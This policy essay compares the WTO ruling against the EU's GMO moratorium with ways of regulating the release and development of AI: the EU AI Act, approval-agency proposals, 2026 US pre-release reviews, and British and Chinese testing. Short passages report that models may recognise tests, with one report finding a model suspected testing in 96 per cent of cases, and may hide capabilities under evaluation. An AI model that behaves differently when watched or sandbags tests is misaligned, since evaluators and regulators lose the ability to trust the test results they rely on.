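Under world trade law, a government that keeps out a foreign food or crop on safety grounds has to give scientific reasons. The United States and Canada challenged the European moratorium at the WTO on 13 May 2003, and Argentina followed a day later. One panel heard all three complaints (DS291, DS292 and DS293). Its report, WTO's *European Communities* (2006), came out on 29 September 2006.

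The complainants challenged the general moratorium, the slow handling of 27 named products, and some member states' bans on GMOs the EU had already approved. They argued that the EU had stopped applying the law that requires approval, but they did not challenge the law itself.

Global Farmer Network's *Decision on EU Biotech Strengthens WTO Rules Based System* counts nine national bans before the panel, by Austria, France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg. The nine bans that governments imposed under the 1990 directive's safeguard clause are a slightly different set, which includes the United Kingdom but not Italy.

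The EU's lawyers denied that there was a moratorium. They also argued that a practice with no formal or informal instrument behind it is not a "measure" that another country can challenge. They defended the national bans as provisional.

Every violation the panel found was of the Agreement on Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (SPS Agreement), which covers rules that protect people, animals and plants from pests, diseases and unsafe food. Governments may choose how much protection they want, but they must base their measures on a risk assessment (Article 5.1), must not keep them without sufficient scientific evidence (Article 2.2), and must complete their approval procedures "without undue delay" (Article 8 and Annex C).

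### Undue delay

The panel found that the EU had applied a general moratorium between June 1999 and August 2003, through the acts and omissions of five member states, the Commission, or both. It classed the moratorium as a procedural decision because the governments had put off final answers without setting any level of protection. The rules on risk assessment therefore did not apply, so the panel had to decide only whether the EU had delayed without good reason, not whether science justified the halt.

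In ASIL's *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report*, the trade lawyer Sungjoon Cho questions the panel's decision to separate the moratorium from the EU's approval law. The panel treated the law as an SPS measure, and the moratorium was arguably just the way governments applied it. If the panel had treated the two together, it would have had to judge whether the EU's caution was justified.

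The panel read "undue delay" as an unjustifiable loss of time, and gave more weight to the reason for a delay than to its length. *WTO Panel Report on the "EC–Biotech" Case* (Oliva and Zarrilli, 2007), an analysis for the United Nations' trade and development body, describes how the panel dealt with two possible excuses.

One justification for delaying approvals was that the old law was inadequate and the new rules on labelling and traceability were not ready. The panel replied that rules the EU had not yet adopted were not EU requirements. Governments that thought labels or tracing essential could have approved the products on those conditions.

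The other justification for delay was that the science was still developing. The panel accepted that a cautious authority may take the time it reasonably needs to be confident about a product, but added that unlimited caution would "swallow the discipline", meaning the duty to decide. An authority can also decide when evidence is limited, because the SPS Agreement lets a government restrict a product provisionally while it looks for more evidence.

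The panel found undue delay for 24 of the 27 products. One of the exceptions was a GM potato whose application had been pending for more than seven years. The panel held that the complainants had not sufficiently shown that the delay was unjustified.

Delay also made some applications pointless. In USTR's *U.S. Answers to Questions Posed* (2004), the U.S. government told the panel that some companies had applied for one version of a product and later for an improved version. Once the first application had stalled for long enough, the company no longer had a reason to pursue it, and its withdrawal would look voluntary in the file.

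### Bans without a risk assessment

The national bans were SPS measures, so the panel did have to look at the science behind them, but only to decide whether the right kind of assessment existed. Both sides agreed that the EU's own scientific committees had carried out proper risk assessments, which were favourable. The panel decided that none of the other studies the six governments relied on counted as a risk assessment. Each government therefore had to show how its ban followed from an assessment that had found the product acceptable.

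The EU replied that responsible governments may act on a minority scientific opinion. The panel agreed only where that opinion is part of the risk assessment itself, and said the EU had not pointed to any such doubts in the committees' work.

The governments' other legal option was Article 5.7, which allows provisional measures when scientific evidence is insufficient. A government using it must rely on the information available, seek more, and review the measure within a reasonable time. The EU argued that whether evidence is "insufficient" depends on how much certainty a government wants before it decides. The panel disagreed, holding that evidence is insufficient only when it is too limited for a risk assessment. Risk assessments already existed for the banned products, so all the bans failed.

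Oliva and Zarrilli worried that if one country's assessment proves that the evidence is sufficient, a second country with different concerns may lose the right to a provisional ban. They also thought this reasoning fitted poorly with a 1998 ruling on beef from hormone-treated cattle, in which the WTO's Appellate Body was more accepting of caution. The EU did not appeal, so the Appellate Body never had to choose between the two approaches.

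### What the panel declined to decide

According to IELP Blog's *From 800 pages to 1* (2006), a lawyer's summary of the interim report, the panel said it had not examined whether GM products are safe, whether they are "like" conventional ones, whether the EU may require approval before sale, whether assessing products one at a time is lawful, or whether the EU's scientific committees had reached the right conclusions.

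Whether products are "like" matters because another part of WTO law forbids treating imports worse than "like" domestic goods. Argentina had argued that European shops could sell conventional maize while its GM maize waited for approval. The panel rejected the claim without deciding whether the two were "like" products. Argentina had not shown that the EU treated them differently because of their foreign origin, and European GMOs were delayed in the same approval process.

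The panel also accepted that a government may have reasons for a rule that fall outside the SPS Agreement. Other agreements, such as the one on technical barriers to trade, then govern the part of the rule based on those reasons.

Because the panel left so much open, opponents of GM crops could also find reassurance in its ruling. The Oakland Institute's *Summary of the conclusions and recommendations* pointed out that the right to regulate GMOs strictly, and even to ban particular products, had not been challenged. According to CORDIS's *WTO reiterates ruling against EU's defacto GM moratorium*, the EU likewise stressed that it could still assess risks before approving seeds.

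### Why the Biosafety Protocol did not help

The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, a 2000 treaty on trade in living GMOs, was written largely with such disputes in mind. Under Article 10(6), a country may decide on an import as it sees fit even when the science is uncertain. The EU asked the panel to interpret the SPS Agreement in light of the treaty and the precautionary principle.

Article 31(3)(c) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires treaty interpreters to take into account other rules "applicable in the relations between the parties". The EU argued that a rule could count even if it did not bind every country in the dispute. The panel read "the parties" as all parties to the treaty being interpreted, here all WTO members. It did not see why a state would let a treaty it had decided not to join change the meaning of one it had accepted. Argentina and Canada had signed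 the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety but not ratified it, and the United States had not signed it. The Protocol had also entered into force only on 11 September 2003, thirteen days after the WTO set up the panel.

That is a reasonable point about the United States, but the test is very hard to meet. Hardly any treaty has every WTO member as a party, and the Protocol failed the test with 135 ratifications. The panel accepted that a treaty that does not bind every member may still help to establish a word's ordinary meaning, much as a dictionary does. When it asked the EU which provisions were relevant, the EU listed some without explaining how they bore on the SPS Agreement, and the panel did not use them.

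The United States argued that the precautionary principle cannot be a legal rule because it has no agreed wording. The panel noted that lawyers were still divided, and wrote that "prudence suggests that we not attempt to resolve this complex issue". Oliva and Zarrilli find this unconvincing, because the panel had just said it would have to take the principle into account if it was a general principle of law.

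The Protocol would probably not have saved the moratorium anyway. It protects a country's right to decide under uncertainty, and the complaint was that the EU had not decided. It also sets a general limit of 270 days for decisions, though authorities can extend this by asking for more information. The Protocol would have been more useful to the six governments with national bans, since its guidelines warn against treating a lack of scientific knowledge as proof of no risk.

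### What the EU changed after losing

By the time the panel ruled, the EU had been approving imports again for more than two years. The EU argued that this made the case moot. The panel disagreed and recommended that the EU bring the moratorium into line with the rules "if, and to the extent that" it still existed.

The complaint may have hastened the end of the moratorium, but the dates don't show whether it did. Bt11 sweetcorn was approved a year after the complaint and a month after the food and feed regulation that the blocking governments had wanted began to apply.

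The national bans were harder to lift. Telos' *GMO's, WTO and the EU* argued that the Commission should welcome the ruling because it had tried for years to get member states to lift bans on approved products. On 18 December 2006, less than a month after the WTO adopted the report, ministers voted on a Commission proposal to make Austria lift its bans on two types of GM maize. Only the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, the Czech Republic and Sweden supported it.

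The EU had until 21 November 2007 to comply, and the parties later extended the deadline to 11 January 2008. Six days after it passed, the United States asked for permission to retaliate by suspending trade concessions. The EU objected, which sent the matter to arbitration, and on 18 February the arbitrator suspended work at both sides' request. WTO (2008) describes the aim as continuing a "constructive dialogue". Under their agreement, arbitration can resume only after a further ruling on whether the EU has complied. USTR still lists the case as pending.

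Canada settled on 15 July 2009. Under the agreement, Canadian and EU officials meet twice a year to discuss market access for biotech crops. The European Commission (2009) said that the EU was not expected to change its rules. Argentina agreed to similar talks in March 2010.

The EU counted 21 authorisations between August 2003 and the Canadian settlement, or about one every three and a half months. By December 2010 the total was 34 (WTO 2010), so the pace after the settlement had risen to about one every six weeks. At the WTO meeting that month, the United States complained that there had been none since August.

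The two sides have repeated this exchange ever since. In USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026), American officials again asked the EU to address its "undue delays" and noted that it had authorised only two products so far that year. In July the EU filed the 210th addendum to its status report. EEAS's *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service, records that member states reached "no opinion" on one batch of GM maize and soybeans in the appeal committee on 2 June, and that the Commission approved it on 29 June. Member states also reached "no opinion" on a second batch on 10 June and 15 July.

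So the EU resumed decisions on imports but kept its law and voting procedure, and its votes continued to deadlock. In practice, the case kept trade in feed moving, which European farmers also wanted, but did not advance cultivation.

### The feed trade

European livestock depend on imported soy for protein. Williams' *EU soybean imports seen at 13.7M tons in 2026/27* uses American government figures to put EU soybean imports at 14 million tonnes in 2025/26. eFeedLink's *EU to receive nearly 20 million tonnes of soybean meal in 2025/26* (2026) gives a forecast of 19.5 million tonnes for soymeal, the protein-rich part left after crushing. Together that is about 33.5 million tonnes. The EU's own crop was 2.8 million tonnes, about 8 per cent of the combined total, and none of it was GM. Imports have been near this level for years, and Fastmarkets' *EU annual imports of soybeans and meal fall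 by 6% and 4.5%* gives 31 million tonnes for 2021/22.

Most of these soybean imports are GM, because farmers in the United States, Brazil and Argentina grow hardly any other kind. A smaller trade serves buyers who want GM-free feed, and several big supermarket chains advertise it, according to a US government report excerpted in Genetic Literacy Project's *USDA* (2021).

The EU has few other sources of soybeans. In 2021/22 Brazil supplied 58 per cent of its soybean imports and the United States 29 per cent. From July 2025 to mid-March 2026 the American share was about 47 per cent, according to UFOP (2026), a German association of oilseed growers. A government that voted to permanently keep out a new American or Brazilian soybean would soon face complaints from its pig farmers, while no similarly influential group has pressed for the right to plant GM crops.

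### Exports lost to the moratorium

The moratorium hardly affected the soybean trade, because the variety that dominated American and Argentine fields had held an EU import approval since April 1996. But American maize sales to Europe collapsed in the late 1990s, because American farmers were adopting new GM varieties that the EU had not approved and grain companies mixed them with other maize.

The economists Anne-Célia Disdier and Lionel Fontagné tried to measure such losses in *Trade Impact of European Measures on GMOs Condemned by the WTO Panel* (2009). They looked at the three kinds of measure that the complainants had challenged and the products each might affect. They used a gravity equation, a standard tool that predicts trade between two countries from the size of their economies, the distance between them and other features of the pair. If Canada, say, exported less of an affected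 product to the EU than the equation predicted, they attributed the shortfall to the measure. The version published in 2010 also presents the result as an estimate of how much the measures reduced the three complainants' exports to the EU.

Disdier and Fontagné measure exports to the EU alone, and a fall in those exports can exceed what exporters lose overall. Suppose a country sold Europe maize worth €100 million a year and now sells the same maize elsewhere for 5 per cent less. Its exports to the EU have fallen by €100 million, but its farmers are only €5 million a year worse off. Part of any estimated loss may also be due to shoppers rejecting GM food rather than to the law.

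### Asynchronous approval

A GMO can interrupt trade when the exporting country approves it before the importing country does. Economists call this asynchronous approval. Thousands of farms deliver to the same silos, barges and ships, and the equipment is never perfectly clean, so traces of a new maize can turn up in a cargo of soybeans. If the EU has not approved that maize, the whole cargo may be illegal. Since 2011 the EU has tolerated traces of up to 0.1 per cent in feed for some GMOs awaiting approval, but it has no such tolerance for food.

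In another example with invented figures, inspectors reject a ship carrying 60,000 tonnes of soybeans, and sending it elsewhere costs the importer €100 a tonne, or €6 million. If one cargo in twenty fails, the expected cost is €300,000 a ship, or €5 a tonne. Over 14 million tonnes a year, that comes to €70 million, which importers add to the price of feed whether or not their own ship is stopped. Traders may also refuse to ship to Europe while the risk lasts, which would cost far more because few countries could replace the lost soy.

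The EU's import rules can also hurt exporters. A seed company that fears rejected cargoes may keep a new variety off the market at home until the EU approves it for import. Farmers in Iowa then have to wait to plant a variety that American regulators have already cleared.

European industry has complained about this as much as foreign governments have. Inf'OGM, a French organisation that monitors GMOs, reported that associations of feed makers, grain traders and biotechnology companies had complained to the EU Ombudsman about slow authorisations. According to the report, the Ombudsman was investigating and expected the Commission's answer by the end of January 2015. These groups stand to gain from faster approvals, but their position on imports is consistent with the trade figures.

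### Third countries

In its first submission to the panel, the United States claimed that the moratorium had led some developing countries to restrict trade in GM products and hold back research. The claim suited the American case, but there is evidence for it. In 2002, during a severe food shortage, Zambia refused American food aid because it contained GM maize. Its government gave health as the main reason and also feared for its farm exports to Europe. According to Oliva and Zarrilli, several countries in sub-Saharan Africa have written strict import rules, using the Biosafety Protocol as the legal basis.

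There is also good evidence that fear of losing export markets is too simple an explanation. Twelve of the 22 countries that grew GM crops in 2006 were developing countries, and they had more than 40 per cent of the area. Argentina, Brazil and Paraguay planted more GM soybeans while selling to Europe. South Africa had 1.4 million hectares of GM crops that year and went on exporting fruit and wine. Much of what African countries sell to Europe, such as coffee, cocoa, tea and cut flowers, has no GM version in commercial use, and African maize mostly goes to African buyers. Planting GM maize would therefore have put few of these exports at legal risk.

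Health fears seem to have mattered at least as much. Kenya banned GM food imports in 2012, shortly after a French study claimed that GM maize caused tumours in rats. The journal later retracted the study, but Kenya kept the ban for ten years. Europe may still have influenced such decisions, because a government with few toxicologists can reasonably ask why Europeans refuse to plant a crop if it is safe. That influence would work through reputation, so estimates of lost exports would not capture it. European rules probably made some African governments more cautious, but nobody has convincingly separated that effect from domestic politics.

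### Refusing and not deciding

Outright refusals also lost at the WTO, so the EU would not necessarily have been safe if it had simply said no. The nine national bans were all refusals, and they all lost. The EU had also openly refused hormone-treated beef. It lost that earlier dispute in 1998 because no risk assessment supported its ban, and from 1999 the United States imposed extra tariffs on about 117 million dollars' worth of European goods a year.

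A complainant has to prove more to challenge a refusal than to challenge a moratorium. Against the moratorium, the three countries had to show only how long approvals had been delayed and that the EU had no good reason for the delay. The safety of GM crops never came up. Against a refusal, they would have had to show that the EU's assessment did not support it. A government whose own scientists have recorded specific doubts has a fair chance of defending a refusal. The panel made this point when it faulted the EU for not identifying any doubts in its committees' opinions.

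For most of the pending crops, the EU had no such doubts on record, and its ministers lacked the votes to refuse approval. They were left making no decision, which was the position that could be challenged with the least evidence.

The EU's own General Court reached a similar view of this behaviour in a case about maize 1507, an insect-resistant variety with the brand name Herculex. EFSA issued six opinions on whether farmers could safely grow it. Weimer and Pisani recount in *EU Adventures of Herculex* that the court condemned the Commission's conduct over the application in September 2013. The judgment obliged the Commission to move the application forward. It did so, but the member states deadlocked again, and no European farmer has been able to plant the maize.

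## Laws and proposals that restrict the release of AI but not research

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, separates research from release much as EU law on GMOs does. The Act requires no permission to train or study a model. A company's duties begin when it sells a system or starts using it. They are heaviest for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and for the strongest general-purpose models, such as those that power ChatGPT.

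### Research under the AI Act

Article 2 of the EU AI Act contains two exemptions for research. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models developed and used "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on any other system until it is placed on the market or put into service. The second exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, just as GMO researchers need consent for a field trial.

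"Placing on the market" means making a system or model available in the EU for the first time. "Putting into service" means supplying a system for first use, either to a customer or "for own use in the Union". A start-up in Lyon can therefore build a recruitment tool without meeting the Act's requirements, but it must meet them before the first customer uses it. A model that a university builds only for its own experiments is exempt.

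*Recital 25* of the EU AI Act cites freedom of science as the reason for the Act's research exemption. Under the same recital, an ordinary AI system remains covered by the Act even when a scientist uses it for research.

Legislators kept this division when they amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which bans systems that produce fake nude images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. According to its preamble, the ban should not prevent companies from developing the technical ability to generate images. A company breaks the law if it releases a system intended for such material, or one that foreseeably produces it and lacks reasonable safeguards.

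### Models that a company uses but does not sell

A company can use a model extensively without releasing it. Matteo Pistillo of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research notes in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025) that OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. He regards it as an open question whether the Act covers internal use, but concludes that it mostly does.

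The argument that the Act covers internal use is simplest for AI systems, since "putting into service" includes a company's own use. It is harder for general-purpose models, because Article 2(1) mentions only placing them on the market. Pistillo relies on recital 97, under which a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. A model can do little until someone connects it to software and data, so most internal models in real use would qualify. Pistillo adds that under the opposite reading, the Act would perversely cover a company's weaker internal systems but not its strongest.

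A company could cite other parts of recital 97 of the EU AI Act in reply. The duties on models do not apply when a company uses its own model purely for internal processes that are not essential to any product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The definition of a general-purpose AI model also excludes models used before release only for research, development and prototyping. But under the same recital, models with "systemic risk" should always be subject to the duties. These sentences are hard to reconcile when a laboratory uses an unreleased model to help build the next one.

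The company could also claim that such a model is used for science and is therefore exempt under Article 2(6). Pistillo reads that exemption narrowly, by analogy with the EU's chemicals law. That law exempts scientific research only if it is done under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, and it treats scaling up production as product development. By that standard, a laboratory that runs a model at full scale to improve its next product is not doing exempt research.

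The European Commission treats some internal use of a model as placing it on the market. According to its *General FAQ*, this includes use in processes that are essential to a product or service for third parties. The guidelines that the FAQ explains are not binding, so a court may eventually have to decide whether such use counts.

Even on the broad reading, a company's own use counts only if it takes place in the EU. Most of the leading Western laboratories do much of their research in California, where a laboratory could use a new model internally for months without the Act applying, unless it used the output in the EU. California's Senate Bill 53 fills part of this gap by requiring large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use.

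### Duties without a permit

A company can release a general-purpose model in the EU without the Commission's approval, but it must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10^25 calculations, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and the company must also test it for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Pistillo points out that these extra duties cover the model's whole life, including development before release, so the research exemption helps the largest developers less than Article 2 suggests.

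The EU AI Act comes closer to blocking release for high-risk systems, because providers must show that a system conforms to the rules before selling it. But in most cases the provider does this assessment itself, so Carpenter and Ezell distinguish the Act from approval regulation.

The high-risk rules are not yet in force. According to the amending regulation, they were delayed because the technical standards and the national authorities meant to oversee the rules were late. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) dates the change to 27 July 2026, six days before the main high-risk rules were due to apply. The dates below come from SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* and the European Commission's timetable for general-purpose models, which HaystackID's *Council clears the AI Act rewrite as the enforcement clock keeps ticking* confirms did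 not change.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission can enforce those duties, including with fines |
| December 2026 | Ban on "nudification" systems; labelling of AI-generated content |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties on general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems (16 months late) |
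| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems inside other products (12 months late) |

The Commission gained the power to fine developers of the strongest models only four months ago, so it is too early to judge how the Act has affected risk or investment.

### Proposals for an approval agency

Stricter proposals would require an authority's approval before release. They are usually modelled on the FDA, the American drug regulator, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus recommended a similar agency to Congress in 2023. Carpenter and Ezell list other proposals that would license the development of models, or the operation of large data centres, as well as release.

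An FDA-style regulator would keep monitoring a model after approving it and could withdraw approval if problems appeared. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) yet meets the conditions that make this work for drugs.

Their first doubt is about what the regulator would approve. A drug is a fixed molecule, but customers can change what a model is able to do by retraining it or connecting it to new tools. The regulator would have to decide which changes make a new product. Requiring approval for every change would overwhelm it, while requiring approval only for the original would leave the version people use unreviewed.

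Testing is also less reliable for AI than for drugs. Doctors know that drugs can damage the liver and how to measure the damage, but nobody has a comparable list of what an AI model might do. People who test models by attacking them tend to try the attacks they can imagine. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests of American finance before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better under test than in use.

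Enforcement takes staff and access. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and AI developers face nothing similar. Even the FDA struggles to enforce its requirements once a product is on sale. Five years after its 2008 drug approvals, companies had completed 26 of the 85 follow-up studies it had attached to them.

Finally, Carpenter and Ezell ask whether a regulator should have to approve not only a model's release but also large training runs, some later modifications, or the data centres that hold the models. They worry that an unreleased model could be stolen. Hardly anyone would steal a failed drug, but a thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, can run the model anywhere. Large training runs need so much computing power that data-centre operators could probably detect them, which would make a rule on training easier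 to enforce.

None of these doubts rules out approval, and Carpenter and Ezell expect better tests and experience with milder rules to weaken some of the doubts. They also think approval is easier where a few large firms dominate. Such firms do dominate frontier development in the United States in 2026, but many companies modify freely downloadable models.

### American reviews before release

In 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, publicly suggested an FDA for AI. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* reports that the industry and other officials pushed back. The order that President Trump signed on 2 June rejected the idea. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) quotes section 3(c), under which nothing in the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". Companies may instead give the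 government up to 30 days to assess a frontier model before release, as Cameron (2026) explains in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, which is longer than an entire product cycle according to *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong.

Ten days after the order, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. One unnamed source told Axios that officials cited a national security threat without giving details and threatened licensing restrictions, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models* (2026). The source also said Anthropic had already completed the government's pre-release tests. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, says the government used export controls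 to force the withdrawal.

Next, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its upcoming model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government approved, according to news reports on 25 June. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed but said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default".

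Neither restriction lasted long. By 10 July the government had approved the latest models of both companies for wide release, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). That is at most 15 days after the request to OpenAI became public and about four weeks after the order to Anthropic. Anthropic had also voluntarily restricted a model in April, when it shared Mythos only with selected partners because of the model's hacking abilities, The Information reports. According to the Center for American Progress, Mythos was publicly accessible before the June order, so Anthropic's own restriction would have lasted about two months.

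Even a two-week wait can matter, because a model does not stay ahead of its rivals for long. If a company expects its model to lead the market for four months, a 30-day review that starts when the model is ready uses up a quarter of that time. The loss is smaller if the government tests the model while the company is still doing its own checks.

The government finished its framework for these reviews by the 1 August deadline but would not disclose the contents (Constantin 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The document was still secret in mid-October, and outsiders did not know, among other things, which models it covers (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). A developer therefore cannot look up what a model must do to pass.

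Critics from different political camps describe the result similarly. The Center for American Progress calls it de facto licensing, and *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the centre-right Foundation for American Innovation, calls it a de facto involuntary preapproval regime. Both are right about release, since a company that declines a "voluntary" review now knows that the government can shut off its product in an afternoon. The order does not restrict training or research. However, the June action against Anthropic barred foreign nationals from the company's models, according to Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release*. Read literally, that would include foreign researchers on Anthropic's own staff, so a rule about access could still disrupt a laboratory.

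Opponents argue that the reviews help China. In August a group of senators warned that developers might delay launches or move money away from frontier work. As evidence, the Office of Senator Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) notes that the share price of one blacklisted Chinese laboratory roughly doubled after the June suspension. The rise shows what some investors expected, but many things move a share price, and the suspension was too short to show where customers would have gone.

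The government has since secured commitments about what happens inside companies. On 30 September, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had agreed to independent audits and stronger internal controls. The companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), which lists SpaceX in place of xAI. These commitments are self-regulation, but unlike the June order, they could cover unreleased models.

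### Britain and China

Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release by agreement with developers, but it has no formal power to approve them. Its December 2026 report *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* includes results for a pre-release version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2. In one evaluation, the model considered that it might be under test in 96 per cent of cases. This makes Carpenter and Ezell's worry about misleading tests a practical problem for anyone who wants to approve models based on test results.

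China has the clearest working example of a law that restricts the release of AI but not research. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) exempt companies and institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the mainland public. Before a company opens a chatbot to the public, it must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm if the service could influence public opinion. In 2024 the standards committee TC260 published detailed criteria for the assessment, which require a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and at least 90 per cent of sampled answers to be acceptable.

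Political content is central to these criteria, so China's approval system does not show whether such a requirement would catch a model that helps hackers. It does show that an authority can process many AI applications. The Cyberspace Administration of China had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025. Chinese developers have meanwhile been catching up with American ones, as the senators' letter acknowledges.

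### Rules that would bind development itself

All these arrangements let a company build whatever it likes before anyone can object. In the Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development*, David Janků argues that this is too late for advanced AI, for several reasons:

- Some dangerous behaviour appears only after release, when millions of people use a model or someone adds tools to it. Researchers have removed a model's safety training for as little as 200 dollars.
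- A capable model may recognise a test and hide what it can do.
- A laboratory may discover that a model is dangerous only after building it. Even if it never releases the model, a thief could copy it or an employee could leak it, as happened with Meta's LLaMA.
- Companies and countries in a race have reasons to cut corners on testing.
- Future systems may keep learning while in use, so that tests done before release stop being valid.

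The first and last of these reasons support closer monitoring after release at least as much as limits on development. The argument about theft is stronger, because rules on release do not cover stolen models or harm from a company's own use of its model. Janků wants governments to define which systems are too risky to build, to require safety guarantees before development starts, and to cooperate internationally so that no country feels it has to race. Such guarantees would be hard to define, because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet.

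Campaigners have proposed simpler limits. In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but the laboratories carried on. In October 2025 the institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks) until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. Such a ban would forbid some research outright, which no EU law on GMOs has done for crops.

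OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a more flexible proposal on 30 November 2026. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), laboratories would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The proposal suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also warned that using it would push laboratories towards reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward that can improve a model without improving its perplexity. Limits on development thus share a problem with approval, because both require someone to measure the risk, and limits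 on development require it earlier.

### Italy's block and Europe's late launches

Italy is the best-studied case of a government suddenly closing access to an AI product. On 30 March 2023 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting such data to train its models, and that ChatGPT did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked Italian users, made changes, and restored the service on 28 April.

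*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) measured the effect on programmers by comparing the hourly output of more than 8,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub in Italy and other European countries. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Searches for tools that get around internet blocks rose at the same time, which probably explains much of the recovery.

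Their later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), covers more than 36,000 users and complicates the result. Less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became slower at routine tasks. ChatGPT was only four months old at the time, so neither result is much evidence of how losing a model would affect a company whose daily work depends on it.

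Investors reacted more strongly. Jeremy Bertomeu and colleagues found that shares in the Italian companies most exposed to generative AI returned about 9 per cent less during the ban than shares in less exposed ones. Losing a chatbot for a month cannot explain a gap that large, because a company whose shares trade at 15 times its yearly profit would lose only about 0.6 per cent of its value if it earned nothing for a month. Investors must have feared a longer ban or stricter rules, unless something else depressed the same shares.

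Companies have also launched AI products late in the EU, or not at all:

| Product | First launch | EU launch | Reason the company or regulator gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Bard | March 2023 | July 2023 | Irish data protection regulator wanted more information |
| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | Dispute over training on Europeans' posts |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | EU competition law |
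| Meta's Llama models that handle images | September 2024 | Withheld | "Unpredictable" European regulation |
| OpenAI's video generator Sora | December 2024 | February 2025 | No specific reason |

None of these delays resulted from a rule requiring approval of AI. Most of the stated reasons concern data protection or competition law, and the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models did not begin until August 2025. The companies also had an interest in blaming regulation. Meta, for example, was campaigning against it at the time.

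Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act for the delay of Apple Intelligence on iPhones in the EU. The act applied to the iPhone's operating system but not the Mac's, and Apple let Europeans use Apple Intelligence on Macs from October 2024, which is consistent with its explanation. EU law is a weaker explanation for Sora's limited release, because OpenAI also left out Britain and Switzerland, which are not bound by it.

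## Which findings carry over from crops to AI

Apple and Meta kept products out of Europe much as Monsanto did, but they may have had different reasons. The crop record can guide AI policy only where the same causes apply. Several people have compared the two technologies, but they have drawn mostly on laboratory research, medicine or national gene laws and paid less attention to what happened to European seed companies.

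### Published comparisons

Andrew Grotto's *Genetically Modified Organisms* calls GMOs "a precautionary tale for AI governance". It first describes them without naming them, in terms that would also fit AI. American public money and mostly American companies produced the technology. Most scientists consider its products safe, but some commentators warn that careless or malicious use could cause catastrophes across the planet. The parallel is closer in politics than in science. In both cases, reassurance from experts does not settle the public's fears, but AI researchers disagree about catastrophic risk far more than plant scientists disagreed about maize.

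*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the American research organisation RAND, compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Its genetic engineering section covers two attempts by scientists to pause their own work. In the 1970s biologists stopped some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, met at Asilomar in California in 1975, and agreed to resume under restrictions. Everyone observed that pause, but later calls to hold off on editing human embryos failed. A Chinese scientist announced the first edited babies in 2018, and leading researchers then disagreed about whether a moratorium would help. Vermeer concludes that a moratorium on AI research is unlikely to succeed without agreement on the risks, and notes that many signatories of the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on AI development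 ignored their own request.

The EU's moratorium on GM crops lasted more than five years without any such agreement, even though the EU's scientific committees kept finding the crops acceptable. A voluntary pause depends on the cooperation of the people who do the work, whereas five governments could block approvals whatever the scientists thought. Vermeer's conclusion therefore applies to voluntary pauses. A legal block on approvals can last without consensus, so it can also remain in place after the reasons for it have gone.

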